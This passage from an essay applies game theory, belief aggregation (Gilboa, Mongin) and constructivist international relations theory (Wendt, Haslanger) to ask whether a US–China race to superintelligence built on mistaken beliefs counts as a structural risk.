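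Suppose two governments wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma because they both put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. Whether their race is structural depends on which game they are actually in.

If the actual game is a stag hunt, both governments racing is an equilibrium under the actual payoffs too. With a true risk of 20%, a government that discovered its mistake would still get −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from stopping, as long as its rival kept racing. A race that began because of a mistake can therefore continue after the mistake is corrected.

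If the actual game is harmony, only mistaken beliefs sustain the race, as in the earlier case where each side's AI had its own 20% chance of escaping. A government that learned the truth would drop out whatever its rival did, and the race would end completely if both learned it. This race fails the strict test because each government could leave and would be better off if it did.

We can find out whether a race based on mistaken beliefs is structural by asking what one side would do if it alone learned the truth. Even if a race rests on a misunderstanding, clearing it up on one side might not end the race.

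### Four sources of belief

Governments can end up racing because of honest uncertainty, carelessness, someone else's deception, or a false belief that has since come true. The table shows whether the race counts as structural risk in each case, for a stag hunt in which each side now expects the other to race.

| Source of the belief | Is there a culprit? | Would different people have avoided the race? | Would correcting one side now end it? |
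|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest uncertainty** | No | No | No |
| **Careless error** | Yes | Only if they would have been more careful in the same job | No |
| **Deception for profit** | Yes | Only if nobody else would have made the same claim | No |
| **A false belief that came true** | Perhaps whoever started it | Perhaps at the start, but not now | No |

The simplest case is a race driven by honest uncertainty. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, both sides build weapons although neither has misjudged the other. Any other sensible leader with the same payoffs and information would do the same. Even if a spy told one side that the other was peaceful, it would still build, because the other side wouldn't have learned the same about it and would build out of fear. Beliefs drive this race, yet it meets every condition of the strict version.

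Carelessness is harder to classify, because it depends on whether a careful person in the same position would have done better. Clarke partly blames the Uber crash on the engineers' incompetence. A commenter on Clarke's post found it hard to believe that the engineers didn't know they were making the car less safe, and suggested that they put looking good first and perhaps told themselves they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk. If most engineers would have given in to that pressure, sacking these engineers would not prevent the next crash.

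*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice", but because the organisational habits that cause the drift also affect the safety processes. The paper draws this pattern from three past technological disasters. Cases chosen because they ended badly can show that such drift happens, but not how often careful organisations avoid it.

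Individual mistakes can also add up to a structural cause when many people are in a position to make them. Suppose that ten developers could each start a race, and that each has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to do so. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Whoever made each of the ten mistakes could have avoided it, but removing any one of them lowers the chance of a race only to 87%.

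Deception looks least like structural risk. Someone who makes up a Chinese AI project to win a government contract has done something wrong, even if the officials who believe it are acting in good faith. If no one else could have told the story convincingly, the race might not have happened without that person. But if a dozen companies would have profited from the same story, another would probably have told it. In that case, the reward for telling it is a structural cause of the race, though the person who told it is still to blame for lying.

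People who profit from a race also create a problem for the strict version's Pareto condition. Suppose a company sells AI to the military and would lose its contracts if the race ended. Joint restraint would be better for both governments but worse for the company, so the race is not Pareto-inferior once we count the company. We could exclude the company because it isn't one of the racers, or argue that the governments could compensate it from their gains. But it would still be false that everyone would be better off without the race, and the company would still have a reason to oppose a treaty.

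The last case is a belief that has made itself true, like the rumour that ruined Merton's sound bank. The rumour was false at first, but once the run was under way, even a depositor who knew how it had started would have been right to join the queue. Catching the person who started the rumour would not have put the money back. If American talk of a race had caused China to start one, Americans who believed China was racing would no longer have a mistake to correct.

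A government that expects its rival to race can make that belief true by acting on it, because the rival reacts to what the government does. Believing that superintelligence is safe doesn't make it safe, since the behaviour of an AI system doesn't depend on what governments expect of it. If anything, confidence makes developers less careful. A race that began with a false alarm about China could therefore continue after China has actually started racing, with governments still wrongly believing that superintelligence is safe.

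### By whose beliefs is the race worse?

Under the strict version, a race is structural only if it is worse for the racers than joint restraint. When the racers disagree about the facts, it isn't obvious whose beliefs we should use to judge whether it is worse.

Suppose that two rivals value winning at 1, losing at −1 and a joint pause at 0, and that for now there is no risk of catastrophe. Each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. Each then expects

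0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

from the race, so both prefer it to the pause. By their own beliefs they are in deadlock, the pause is the Pareto-inferior outcome, and there is no trap to escape from.

But the two chances add up to 140%, so at least one side is wrong. If p is the actual chance that the first side wins, the race is worth 2p − 1 to the first side and 1 − 2p to the second. These add up to zero, so at most one side can gain from the race, and at even odds neither does.

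Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a very similar example about a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both expect to gain from the duel and prefer to fight. Under the usual Pareto principle, society should therefore prefer the duel too. Gilboa and colleagues think society has no reason to accept an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs, though they don't claim to have shown that the duel is wrong.

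The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had already named this problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. They agree on the bridge only because they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it should not count in favour of building the bridge, because the reasons behind it conflict.

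Washington and Beijing could also agree to race for conflicting reasons. Each would race because it expected to win, and each would regard the other's victory as a disaster. We could not conclude from their agreement that the race was good for them, or from Mongin's argument that it was bad.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for telling such cases apart. Two people who swap an apple for a banana because their tastes differ can both be right, but two people who bet on the price of oil because they disagree about how likely a high price is can't both be right about the odds. The test therefore requires both that everyone agree to the deal and that there be a single belief about the facts under which everyone would still prefer it. None of the parties needs to hold that belief.

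The race between two overconfident rivals fails this test, because 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p cannot both be positive. A race can pass if both governments expect to benefit even from losing. In the earlier example of a deadlock between sceptics, both see almost no danger and a modest prize, so both gain from the race whatever their chances of winning. The test therefore separates a real deadlock, in which neither side would gain from a treaty, from one that exists only because both sides expect to win.

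Adding a small risk of catastrophe strengthens the case against the overconfident race. With D = −9 and q = 2%, each rival still expects about 0.21 from the race, so both reject a pause. But their actual payoffs now add up to −0.36, whoever is more likely to win. If each side's true chance of winning is between 41% and 59%, the race is worse than a pause for both. Outside that range, the favourite gains from the race, but less than the other side loses.

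Even then, both sides could do better than the race if one can make concessions to the other, for example on trade. Suppose one side really has a 70% chance of winning. The race is worth 0.21 to it and −0.57 to its rival. If they pause and the weaker side makes concessions worth 0.3, the stronger side gets 0.3 and the weaker side gets −0.3, so both are better off. A similar deal exists for any odds. This is close to the test that the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong use, as Gilboa and colleagues describe it. Under that test, an outcome is inefficient if, for every belief in the range between the parties' own beliefs, there is some alternative that everyone would prefer. The alternative can differ from belief to belief.

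No such deal is possible while each side thinks it is the favourite. Each would want concessions worth at least 0.21 to give up the race, and they can't both receive more than they give. At a 2% risk and even odds, the actual game is a prisoner's dilemma, so without a treaty they would race even if they knew the odds. Their overconfidence stops them from wanting the treaty that could end the race, but it doesn't cause the race.

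These tests assume that each side can put a number on its chances, which is doubtful for a race to a technology that nobody has built. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their test may be too narrow for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities.

Agreement about the facts can also mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and keep the result to themselves. Someone then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. A person who has drawn a white ball will say no, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say no, an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is even and both people are wrong.

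Something similar could happen with AI if each government saw one alarming test result and kept it secret. Each would think its result was probably a quirk of one model, and would tell an outsider that advanced AI in general is safe. Someone who knew both results might reasonably conclude that it is not. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the 2004 proposal by Gilboa and colleagues, which can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would give up after pooling their information.

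For the strict version of structural risk, it makes most sense to use the actual payoffs where we can estimate them. Where we can't, we can check whether the conclusion holds across a range of odds. If we used each side's own beliefs instead, a race between two overconfident governments could fail to count as structural risk because both wanted it, even though at even odds it would leave both worse off.

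### Are shared beliefs part of the structure?

Some theorists would reject the contrast between beliefs and structure. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that shared beliefs make up much of structure. He points out that British missiles mean something different to the United States than Soviet missiles do, and that American power means something different to Canada than to Cuba. A count of weapons can't explain these differences. Realist theories of international politics say that states have to fend for themselves because no world government protects them. Wendt replies that states learned to behave this way by dealing with each other, and that if the United States and the Soviet Union decided they were no longer enemies, the Cold War would be over.

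Wendt's later book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), distinguishes systems in which states see each other as enemies, rivals or friends. It names four things that can move states from one kind of system to another: interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. On this account, the story that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence is part of the structure each government faces, just as the number of chips each has is, and an official in either government can't remove it by ceasing to believe it.

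The philosopher Sally Haslanger's work supports a similar conclusion, although she writes mainly about race and gender. She thinks social structures consist partly of material resources and partly of shared ways of interpreting the world, which people pick up by taking part in ordinary practices. These interpretations can be false or distorted and still shape what everyone can sensibly do, so persuading a few people won't change the practice. If this is right, a belief doesn't have to be true, or even reasonable, to be structural.

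Critics of Wendt think this overstates the role of beliefs. In an article whose title begins with his slogan, *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Davide Fiammenghi calls the slogan true only "in a trivial sense". The stag hunt shows one way it could be trivial. Two states would stop racing if they trusted each other and both knew it, but neither learns from this how to build that trust, or what to do while the other is still arming. The slogan is false in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust would not be enough to stop the race.

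A more practical objection is that particular people are responsible for error and deception, and calling the results structural excuses them. A company that exaggerates the Chinese threat, or an official who repeats a figure without checking it, could have acted differently. If everyone attributes the outcome to incentives, such people have less reason to be careful. Shah's remark about Boeing supports this objection, since investigators who blamed the structure of the aircraft market would have been less likely to find out who approved the design. The objection is strongest where the race is really a harmony game, because telling the participants the truth would then be enough to make them stop racing.

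In a stag hunt, neither side could safely quit the race on its own, even if everyone agreed on who had started it. Those who want to name culprits are right about who is responsible, and Wendt and Haslanger are right that a belief can trap people who don't hold it. These claims conflict only if we insist, as the DeepMind summary does, that nobody is at fault in a structural risk. It would be better to drop that condition and keep the requirement that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented the harm. For the strict version, this means dropping the requirement that nobody acts out of malice.

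Governments already treat bank runs this way. They can prosecute someone who spreads a false rumour about a bank, which discourages others from doing the same. To stop a run, they guarantee deposits, so that each depositor can leave money in the bank without guessing what the others will do.
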